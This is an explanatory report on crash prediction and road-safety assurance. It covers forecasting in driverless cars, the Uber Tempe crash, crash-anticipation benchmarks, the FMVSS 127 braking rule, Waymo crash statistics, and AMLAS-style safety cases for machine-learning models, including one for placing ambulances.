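A planner should use the whole forecast, including the unlikely paths. If it uses only the most likely path, it will treat a pedestrian who will probably wait as certain to wait. If it makes an emergency stop for every possible path, the car will hardly move. Slowing down early is often the best response to an uncertain forecast. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead and the brakes take half a second to act. A car travelling at 50 km/h will hit the pedestrian at about 40 km/h, but a car that has already slowed to 30 km/h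 will stop about 3 metres short. If the pedestrian stays on the kerb, the car has lost a few seconds and the driver behind has had time to react.

Confidence can also be misplaced on unfamiliar roads. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested a system that checks for conflicts between its forecasts and what other road users may intend. The system raised 0.34 false alarms a minute on familiar roads and 7.5 a minute on highway recordings. It used a yellow centre line to find lanes, which those highways lacked. In 44 of the 60 highway alarms, it combined an ambiguous forecast with a "block" hypothesis, to which it gave a median confidence of 84 percent. The size of the increase is uncertain because the familiar-road figure comes from two alarms in under six minutes and the two sets of recordings had different sampling rates.

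Some newer planners use a world model, which generates video of possible futures on the road so that the planner can compare the possible results of each action. These models learn mostly from drives that ended safely, so they may rarely generate a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a model designed to correct this. Given real crash scenes half a second before impact, the model generated a collision in 86 percent of its futures, compared with 8 percent for crash-free clips from the same dataset. The researchers point out that inventing a collision makes a safe path look bad, and missing one makes a dangerous path look acceptable. Half a second also leaves little time to respond, since even immediate hard braking would reduce a car's speed by only about 13 km/h.

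### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, published a reconstruction of what the software had predicted:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
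|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's lane |

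The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software failed, mainly in classifying her and predicting her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each forecast also seems to have been a single path, with no allowance for the software having just reclassified her.

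The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid false alarms, Uber had designed it to then suppress braking for one second while it checked that the danger was real and gave the operator time to take over. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 17 miles per hour.

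The operator could have prevented the crash but was looking at a phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the test software. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided the crash in 17 of them.

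### Predicting crashes from video

Other systems skip the separate steps and learn to predict a crash directly from dashcam video. Researchers call this crash anticipation. The model outputs a probability of a crash in the next few seconds, and the system warns the driver if the probability exceeds a threshold.

The usual test sets contain far more crashes than real driving does. *NSF-HRPT* (2026) describes two of them, in which 620 of 1,750 clips and 1,500 of 4,500 clips contain a crash. It calls this "natural class imbalance", but the imbalance in ordinary driving is much greater. As with the crash-risk models tested earlier, precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision on the road.

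Older studies also overstated how early their models could warn. If a false alarm happened to come four seconds before a crash, researchers credited the model with four seconds' warning. *BADAS* (2025) found that some older methods appeared to predict collisions 9 to 10 seconds ahead, which it calls physically implausible. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) counted an alarm as a warning only if it came after a human annotator could see the danger developing. In its larger dataset, annotators could first see the danger an average of 1.86 seconds before the crash.

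Zhao and colleagues' own model estimates the chance of a crash at each tenth of a second over the next two seconds. The table shows its average recall when the false-alarm rate stays below a cap:

| Time before the crash | False-alarm rate up to 10% | False-alarm rate up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.0 seconds | 67% | 34% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 seconds | 40% | 9% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 seconds | 21% | 2% |

Even the stricter cap, 1 percent, allows too many false alarms for a real car. The researchers consider more than one a minute unacceptable. They calculated the rates on half-second clips, so if the alarms were spread evenly, 1 percent would mean 1.2 false alarms a minute and 10 percent would mean 12. With a tolerable number of false alarms, this model would give hardly any warning more than a second ahead.

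Newer results look much better. *Beyond the Beep* (2026), by Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues at Nexar, a dashcam company that sells the technology, describes BADAS-2.0, a model trained on 178,500 labelled videos. On a test of 888 clips that emphasises rare situations, it detected 91.3 percent of events before they happened, with an average warning of 1.31 seconds. It detected 78.9 percent of events involving animals, which can run into the road almost without warning.

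A collision warning of 1.31 seconds is much more useful to an automatic braking system than to a driver. At 50 km/h, automatic brakes that took 0.3 seconds to act could stop a car just before it hit a stationary obstacle. A driver who reacted in one second would hit the obstacle at about 42 km/h, and one who needed 1.5 seconds would not brake before impact. At 100 km/h, even the automatic brakes would only reduce the impact speed to about 70 km/h.

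On a separate test, BADAS-2.0 had a false positive rate of 4.6 percent, down from 10.9 percent for its predecessor. Goldshmidt and colleagues write that recall did not fall, but their detailed results for pedestrians show that it fell from 94.9 to 93.7 percent and that the average warning fell from 1.68 to 1.32 seconds. The change in recall could be due to chance, but losing a third of a second matters when a car needs most of the warning time to stop.

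Each prediction uses two seconds of video. If ordinary driving produced false positives as often as the test clips did, a driver would get about 83 an hour. Ordinary driving is probably easier to classify, but the test does not measure how much easier.

Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, tested models second by second, which is closer to real use. Their system can stay silent, warn the driver, or wait and examine the next frames more closely. It raised an alarm in 88 percent of the dangerous videos, but only 19 percent of the seconds it flagged fell within the five seconds before a dangerous event. An open version of BADAS did almost as well, at 88 and 18 percent. The second figure would be far lower for both systems in real driving, where dangerous events are much rarer than in the test set, in which 794 of the 1,219 videos contained one.

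### The American braking rule

Almost all new American cars already come with automatic emergency braking, but no federal standard for its performance is in force yet. NHTSA issued one, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They will also have to brake automatically for imminent collisions with vehicles at up to 90 miles per hour and with pedestrians at up to 45.

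The standard also tests for needless braking. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists two tests. In one, the car drives over a steel roadworks plate, which can look like an obstacle on radar. In the other, it drives between two vehicles outside its path. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking, about a third of the braking in a hard stop.

These tests can catch two well-known faults but cannot measure how often a car brakes needlessly in traffic. A system that braked needlessly once every 10,000 miles would very probably pass them. In a fleet of 100 million cars that each drove 10,000 miles a year, it would brake needlessly 100 million times a year. Measuring that rate requires records from many cars over many miles.

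Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, or September 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal is open for public comment for 60 days, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts it, although the press release is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. A court challenge by the carmakers' association has been on hold since February 2025.

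NHTSA's reason for the delay is that in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Safety campaigners call it "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. If that is right, selling two more model years of cars that do not meet it would lead to about 720 more deaths over the life of those cars. The number would be lower if many cars met the standard early, or if rushed systems would have caused crashes by braking needlessly.

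### Standards for faults, limits and AI

Carmakers also follow international standards when developing such systems. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor connection or a software bug that disables the brakes. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. A rating of D requires the most rigorous work.

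A car can also cause harm when every part works as designed. In Tempe, the sensors and computers were working, but the design could not predict the path of a person crossing away from a crosswalk. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of limitation, along with foreseeable misuse. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A low sun that hides pedestrians from the camera is a known hazard, so engineers can test for it and fix or restrict the system. An unknown hazard could be a costume or bicycle load that the software has never encountered. Developers have to search for unknown hazards through varied road tests and simulations, and argue that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low.

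ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in vehicles. It covers setting safety requirements for a model, choosing and checking its training data, testing it, and monitoring it once it is on the road. A developer following it would have to check, for example, whether the training data contained enough pedestrians at night. None of these standards sets a minimum recall or a maximum false-alarm rate for predicting collisions, so developers have to choose and justify those figures for their own system.

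### Driverless cars and human drivers

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In July 2026 IIHS published an independent comparison covering about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Those figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 60 to 76 percent, allowing for chance in that count and treating the human rate as exact.

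Waymo's own figures from September 2026 cover 271 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as calling this an 82 percent reduction. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The same calculation gives a confidence interval of about 79 to 84 percent for the reduction.

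These intervals account only for chance, and most objections are to the comparison itself. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data is much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. American driverless-car companies have to report many minor crashes of the kind that human drivers often don't report. Counting every report would make Waymo look worse than it is, so researchers try to compare only crashes that both sets of data would include.

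Waymo's published method also raises the human crash rate to account for the injury crashes not reported to police, which Blincoe and colleagues estimate at 32 percent of the total. If the September figures include that correction, removing it would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82 to about 73 percent.

The choice of city matters more. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception to the overall result. The overall figure therefore depends partly on where the cars drove most, and it may not hold in a city with snow or very different streets.

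The human average also includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. It is a fair benchmark for whether replacing typical drivers reduces crashes, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are still difficult to compare because Americans die in crashes about 1.1 times per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of average driving would involve only about three deaths.

On balance, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in most of the cities studied is strong, but a crash rate is a much weaker measure of how well the cars predict collisions. It reflects the whole service, including the sensors, the speed, the choice of roads and a computer driver that isn't distracted by a phone. A cautious car with mediocre forecasts could therefore crash less than a faster car with excellent ones. The rate captures some of the harm from needless braking, because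 it includes crashes in which someone runs into the back of a Waymo, but it leaves out near misses and crashes between other drivers who swerve around a stopped car. To assess the forecasts, an evaluator would have to compare the predicted paths and probabilities with what road users then did, and count the needless stops.

### Junctions that warn drivers

A sensor mounted at a junction may be able to detect a cyclist whom a building hides from an approaching car. On 1 December 2026, UCLA announced InfraShield, a three-year project with a $5.7 million contract from the Federal Highway Administration. UCLA's *Stopping road collisions before they happen* describes a prototype that will use cameras, radar and other sensors to predict road users' movements. The system could warn people through roadside signs and sounds, phones or connected cars, and in an emergency could change the traffic signals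 to give people more time to clear the junction.

Roadside systems face the same problem with false alarms. *HERMES* (2026) predicted conflicts at junctions with traffic signals, and its best model detected 95.7 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of safe sequences. XGBoost, a tree-based method, detected 61.5 percent at the same false-alarm rate. But even at that rate, a junction with 10,000 safe sequences a day would produce 500 false warnings, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the warning sign. Warning only the people predicted to collide would disturb fewer people. A junction system also needs to show when it is out of order, because drivers who rely on it may otherwise assume that no warning means the road is clear.

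The UCLA team will test its prototype on a closed course in Northern California and then at real junctions, aiming to cut collisions by 10 to 25 percent. A trial at only a few junctions would record too few crashes to show whether it succeeds. To distinguish a 10 percent fall from chance, a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 730 crashes in the "before" period and an equally long "after" period, and even then it would detect the fall only about half the time. At five crashes per junction per year, that means monitoring 146 junctions for a year before and a year after. A 25 percent fall would need about 22 junctions. With fewer, the researchers will have to rely on near misses and show that fewer near misses at these junctions mean fewer crashes.

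## The evidence needed before a prediction may guide decisions

Most organisations that want to act on crash predictions will, like the UCLA team, have to decide before they have seen enough crashes to be sure. A safety case requires them to state their assumptions, though it does not remove the uncertainty.

### How AMLAS builds the argument

Engineers at the University of York developed a method for writing safety cases for machine-learning models, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

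| Stage | What the team starts with | What the team produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system, and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the model's role | Safety requirements for the part that contains the model |
| Requirements | The requirements for that part | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are the right ones |
| Data | The model's requirements | Requirements for the data, and separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification |
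| Model learning | The development and internal test data | A chosen model, its test results and a log of design decisions |
| Verification | The model and the verification data | Independent test results for every requirement |
| Deployment | The verified model and the system it will join | Tests of the whole system, and plans for monitoring it and handling errors |

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, revised the method and illustrated it with a camera system that recognises stop signs. In the scoping stage, engineers decide how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then set requirements for the detector. In the example, it must detect a stop sign in 95 percent of video frames taken within 80 metres of it, place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position,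 and falsely report a sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames.

At ten frames a second, that last figure would allow up to 360 false detections an hour. The car is safe only if the braking software waits until the same object is detected in several frames. Even that may not be enough, because an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next. This is why AMLAS starts from the whole system rather than the model's accuracy.

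In the requirements stage, the team translates these targets into scores it can calculate for a model. In the example, one score combines recall, precision and accuracy of position, and the model must reach 0.90 on it, including in rain, fog and glare. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on a single measure can produce a system that passes its tests but behaves in unintended ways. The team therefore has to show that any model scoring 0.90 also meets all three original targets.

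The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. Completeness is harder. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that has to recognise 43 kinds of sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A team is unlikely to have pictures of them all, but it can list the missing ones and explain why they don't matter. For a crash-risk model, the list of missing data should include injured cyclists whom police never recorded.

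The developers then train several models, choose one and record their reasons. People who did not build the model test it on the verification data, which the developers must not have seen, so that they cannot tune the model to pass. The testers look for difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. Finally, the team tests the model inside the real system. A car's computer may need a compressed version of the model, for example, which could be less accurate than the one that passed.

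Each stage produces part of a written argument, and the parts form a tree of claims. The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirements as part of this system and in these surroundings. The narrower claims below it are that the requirements are the right ones, that the data are good enough, that the model passed independent tests, and that it still works once installed. A document or test result supports each of these. If a claim fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage. For example, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, describes a failed verification test that sends the team back to its data.

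The whole tree depends on somebody having already identified the right hazards for the system, which AMLAS states as an assumption but does not test. Uber's test car in Tempe had no provision for pedestrians away from a crossing. A team that started from a list of hazards with the same omission could have completed all six stages without noticing it.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders usually can't check them. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, is an exception. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and a complete AMLAS safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

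When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, and an anomaly detector doesn't reject the image as too different from the training data, the car brakes as hard as it can. The safety case covers two hazards, failing to detect a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. It applies only to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

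Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images:

| Measure | Limit in the specification | Neural network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

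Borg and colleagues' results table shows that neither SMIRK's neural network alone nor the full system met every requirement, although they conclude that SMIRK did. Their specification allows at most 1 percent of five-image sequences to have more than one miss, but they used a limit of 3 percent when reporting the results. By the original limit, the neural network alone fails on false detections and the full system fails on repeated misses.

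Another weakness of the anomaly detector is that it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, while cutting false detections from 330 to 23. Over all distances, 92 percent of the additional misses were images of the adult male figure. The only adult man in the verification data was a construction worker, while the training data had shown people in casual and business clothes. The detector was meant to reject objects that aren't people, but it seems to have rejected a person in unfamiliar clothes. Cars are quite likely to encounter road workers, yet Borg and colleagues don't list them among the system's known weaknesses, which include distant children and partly hidden pedestrians.

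In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. SMIRK didn't brake for any of the 13 simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, that crossed the car's path.

None of this shows that SMIRK would be safe on a real road, and Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever install it in a real vehicle. The case is useful because it is detailed enough for a reader to find a changed limit and a blind spot for construction workers, which they could not have found in a press release giving 94.4 percent accuracy.

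### A safety case for placing ambulances

The same method can work for a forecast that advises people. A hypothetical city has 40 zones, and crews at fixed stations can reach all of them within 15 minutes. The city also has four spare crews and wants to use a crash forecast to decide, every four hours, where they should wait. Wherever they wait, they can reach 20 of the zones within 8 minutes.

The safety case should begin with the narrow claim that the forecast is acceptably safe for placing the four spare crews. This claim does not cover moving the fixed crews, choosing which crew answers a call, or cutting the number of crews. If the city closes a station or changes the zones, the claim lapses until somebody has checked the argument again.

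The city then has to say how much risk is acceptable. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as what it replaces. That is a sensible minimum, but a system could meet it while making one district less safe, so the city should also apply the rule to each district.

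Dong and colleagues use fault trees to turn a target for the whole system into a target for the model. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In this city, a badly injured person waits more than 15 minutes if no spare crew covers the zone and the nearest fixed crew is already out. Suppose the city accepts such a wait in 1 of every 200 severe crashes, and the nearest fixed crew is out 5 percent of the time. If the two failures are independent, the forecast may leave up to 10 percent of severe crashes uncovered, because 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The model must therefore achieve at least 90 percent recall with 20 zones flagged.

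The forecast may well be more likely to miss a crash when the nearest fixed crew is out. On a stormy evening, for example, crashes happen in unusual places and crews are busy everywhere. If the nearest fixed crew is out in 20 percent of the crashes that the forecast misses, long waits will be four times as common as the city intended. Before relying on the 90 percent figure, the city should check its own records to see how often the crew was out when the forecast missed a crash.

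Here are the main hazards, with a requirement and the evidence for each:

| Hazard | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The spare crews leave a dangerous zone uncovered | At least 90% of severe crashes happen in the 20 covered zones | Severe crashes in the ambulance log from a period the developers have not seen |
| The forecast understates the need in one district | In each of five districts, actual crash calls are within 20% of the forecast | The ambulance log, split by district and by day and night |
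| A better average hides very long waits | Crews reach 99.5% of severe crashes within 15 minutes, and no district waits longer than it would with crews at fixed stations | Replays of past days, then measured response times |
| A data feed stops or carries wrong times | Within 10 minutes, the software warns staff and withdraws its plan | Tests in which staff cut off, delay or corrupt the feed |
| Dispatchers trust a wrong map | Dispatchers reject at least 90% of clearly wrong plans | Exercises with planted errors |

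The percentages are illustrative, and each real service would have to justify its own. The calibration requirement uses the ambulance service's log because police records miss too many injuries. The requirement also needs enough calls to be a fair test. Even if a district's forecast of 100 calls is exactly right on average, the actual number will fall outside 80 to 120 by chance about one time in 20. With a forecast of 25 calls, the actual number will differ by more than 20% about a third of the time, so the city would often blame the model for chance variation.

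Testers can check in an afternoon how a prediction system responds to bad data. They should include faults that leave the data feed running, such as the switch from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock that researchers found in Tennessee's crash records, because a test that only disconnects the feed would miss them.

The last hazard is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Hawkins and colleagues say that a team should allow for it when relying on a person to catch the model's errors. To test for this bias, a trainer could show dispatchers a plan that sends all four spare crews to one side of the city and see who objects. Dispatchers will probably be more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary night shift, so the results are likely to overstate somewhat how well they catch errors.

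### How many crashes a test needs

Suppose the model's true recall is only 90 percent. The chance that it catches 29 severe crashes in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times, which is 4.7 percent. A model with lower recall would be even less likely to do it. If the model does catch 29 out of 29, the city can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its recall is at least 90 percent. In general, the number of crashes needed without a miss is:

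n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(required recall), rounded up

The test needs 46 crashes to support the same claim if the model misses one, and 61 if it misses two. Showing that the model meets a requirement of 95 percent recall would take 59 crashes without a miss.

These are minimum numbers, and a good model can fail such a small test. A model with a true recall of 95 percent has only a 23 percent chance of catching 29 severe crashes in a row. To give that model about an 80 percent chance of passing, the city would need a test with roughly 200 severe crashes, of which the model could miss up to 12.

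If the city has 40 severe crashes a year, it will take about nine months to record 29 and five years to record 200. Testing recall separately in five districts, with 29 crashes in each, would take more than three and a half years even if the crashes were evenly spread. To show directly that the whole system meets its target, with crews reaching 99.5 percent of severe crashes within 15 minutes, the city would need 598 severe crashes in a row without a late arrival, which would take about 15 years.

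The city therefore has to break its target into parts that it can test sooner. It can use all emergency calls, not just crashes, to measure how often the nearest fixed crew is out. It can test the model on severe crashes from past years if the developers didn't use them to train or choose it. It could also pool its data with data from similar cities, or test the model on crashes of all severities, but it would have to argue that the results apply to its own severe crashes. The safety case should include these arguments so that others can challenge them.

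The calculation also assumes that the test crashes are a fair sample of those that will occur when the service is in use. Twenty-nine crashes from one icy week would provide little evidence of recall in summer. Dong and colleagues base their reliability estimates on an operational profile, a description of how often each condition occurs in real use. The difficult cases that AMLAS testers look for are good for finding faults, but recall on foggy nights alone is not an estimate of recall over a year.

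Repeating the test until the model passes would defeat its purpose. A model with 90 percent recall has a 4.7 percent chance of passing a single test of 29 crashes, but a 38 percent chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The city should write down the test period and the pass mark beforehand, and if the developers change the model, test it again on new crashes.

A short run of successes, such as SMIRK's braking tests, can prove little. The team ran the 13 tests with simple shapes, repeated them with small random changes, and saw no needless braking. Even if those 26 runs had been a random sample of real encounters, they would show only that the rate of needless braking was below about 11 percent.

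### Releasing a forecast in stages

A city can limit the harm from a bad forecast by introducing it gradually. At each stage, one named person should decide whether to continue, using conditions that the service wrote down beforehand:

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past data | The forecast meets its recall and calibration requirements and does better than a table of past averages | An analyst who did not build the model |
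| Silent run | Live forecasts meet the calibration requirement, and every data failure triggers the fallback | The head of the control room |
| Limited trial, with the fixed stations as a fallback | No district waits longer than the agreed limit, and dispatchers can refuse plans without delay | The medical director |
| Wider use | The service has a plan for monitoring the forecast and the power to switch it off | The chief executive |

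In a silent run, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment, the model makes live forecasts that the service records and scores but doesn't act on. This can reveal problems that don't show up in past data. For example, crash reports may look complete in an archive but arrive three days late in practice. To check for this, an analyst can rerun the same model a month later on the complete data and compare the two sets of forecasts. If they differ greatly, leakage probably inflated the model's results on past data.

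A three-month silent run would include only about ten severe crashes, too few to test recall. It also can't show how dispatchers will use the map or what happens when crews move. Finding that out requires a trial in which people act on the forecast but can still overrule it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for an eye-disease system, which advises hospital doctors for six months while they continue to make every diagnosis.

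The ambulance service could begin with weekday shifts, alternating weekly between using the forecast and keeping crews at fixed stations. If response times typically vary by about four minutes either side of the average, about 250 calls under each plan would usually be enough to detect a one-minute increase in the average wait. Detecting a 7.5-second improvement, as in one of the Nashville simulations, would take about 16,000 calls under each plan, so the limited trial is mainly a check for harm.

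Missouri's I-270 pilot shows why the service should set its conditions in advance. For the crash predictions, the pilot was in effect a long silent run, in which predictions are made but not acted on. If the department had agreed at the start how many predictions had to be right, it could have used the results to decide whether to use the tool.

People may not want to be named as the decision-maker. Borg and colleagues found that their industry partners did not want their names anywhere that might suggest liability, even for a system that would only run in a simulator. But if nobody will sign, the city should ask what those who refused know about the evidence.

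### Different evidence for different uses

A city doesn't need the same evidence for a list of junctions as a carmaker needs for automatic brakes:

| | Planning list | Stationing forecast | Braking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of the model | Ranking of sites on later years' crashes | Recall with a fixed number of covered zones, and calibration by district | Missed collisions and needless stops, in varied conditions |
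| Who can catch an error | Engineers, over months | Dispatchers, within minutes | Usually nobody |
| Fallback | Minimum standards and residents' reports | Fixed stations | A separate braking system, lower speed |
| Hardest thing to show | That the list has not left out dangerous sites | That no district waits longer | That rare failures are rare enough |

A planning list needs less proof of accuracy than the other uses because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary inspection. Any road works that follow the inspection need their own evidence. Much of the effort of testing the list should go into checking low-ranked junctions, which Calgary's review left out.

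A braking system needs far more evidence because it acts on its own and very often. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car makes fewer than one needless emergency stop per 100,000 miles, a carmaker would have to drive about 300,000 miles without one. A large fleet can cover that distance quickly, but a city has to wait for severe crashes to happen before it can check its predictions of them.

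### Objections to safety cases

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that they can become paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

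AMLAS could fail in the same way, because a team can produce all the required documents without anyone reading them. The safety case is a paper exercise if no test result could change the release decision. The best protection is to tie the case to that decision, so that a failed requirement stops the release.

A related worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The American engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will do so, and that they would do better to look for ways it is unsafe. Independent testing and hidden verification data help, but SMIRK had both and its results were still judged against a looser limit than the one in its specification. A city could also pay somebody to write the opposite case, arguing that the forecast will leave people waiting. It could publish the requirements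 before the results, so that any later change to a limit would be obvious.

AMLAS has already been useful for systems that only advise people, as most crash forecasts do, although York's engineers wrote it for autonomous machines. Paterson and colleagues describe its use for a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hardest part was defining the scope and the safety requirements, which required doctors, developers and safety engineers to work out together how a recommendation could lead to unsafe treatment. Dispatchers would have to do the same for an ambulance forecast.

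AMLAS has also been applied to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once the system was in use, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified during design. It could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on the image. A crash map could similarly mislead people by giving the right total for a district but drawing attention to only one of its dangerous roads. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this, so the team has to watch people using the map.

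The objection is still partly right, because AMLAS covers the model and its place in the system but not staffing, training or how a control room works. Paterson and colleagues say that teams must combine it with other guidance, and that it needs further work for graph neural networks, which many of the newer crash-risk models use.

Small cities will find it harder to produce this evidence, and an ambulance service with one analyst can't do all the work involved. The original version of AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine learning, calls for 34 documents, datasets and other items. Researchers from six organisations produced all of them in a two-year project for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system limited to one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather.

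Hawkins and colleagues say that the independence of testing should be proportionate to how critical the model is, and the same principle could apply to the rest of the assurance work. For a forecast used only to place spare crews, the safety case might be ten pages long, with the table of hazards, the test results and the names of the people who decided. The supplier could provide the evidence that is the same for every customer, such as how it trained the model. The city would still have to check its own data, districts and fallback, because nobody else's tests cover them.

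Some towns will be too small even for this. A town with five severe crashes a year would need almost six years to record 29. If it has no convincing evidence from similar places, it should keep its crews at fixed stations, which would probably delay help only slightly.

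## After release: drift, feedback and proof of benefit

A safety case describes a model as it was when testers last checked it. After release, roads, traffic, sensors and crash records keep changing. These changes, called drift, can make the model less accurate even if nobody alters it. Acting on the predictions also changes the data, because patrols sent in response affect both which crashes happen and which ones police record.

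### Why a released model goes out of date

Some drift comes from real changes on the road. A new bypass takes traffic off the old main street, or more people start cycling to work, and crashes move to different places. Other drift comes only from changes in how data are collected. Police may adopt software that classes more injuries as serious, or an agency may change its camera settings. The U.S. Department of Transportation blames changed camera settings for extra false alerts in Missouri's I-270 pilot. An agency has to find out which kind of drift it has, because a real increase in danger calls for more patrols or road works, while a change in data collection calls for corrected data.

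*Amending the Heston Stochastic Volatility Model to Forecast Local Motor Vehicle Crash* (2022) compared several ways of forecasting crash rates in Washington, D.C. All of them performed poorly once the pandemic began in 2020 and lockdowns abruptly changed travel. People commuted less and drove differently. The study cites federal figures in which night-time and speeding-related crashes each rose 11 percent, and weekend and alcohol-related crashes each rose 9 percent.

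According to a 2026 report for the Michigan Department of Transportation, traffic fell sharply early in the pandemic while deaths and serious injuries rose in many places. A safety performance function for serious crashes predicts fewer crashes when traffic falls, so it would have predicted a decrease in those places. An agency also can't assume that its old model will be accurate again once traffic returns to normal. Caltrans, California's transportation department, reports that severe crashes rose during the recovery even though traffic had only returned to its earlier volume.

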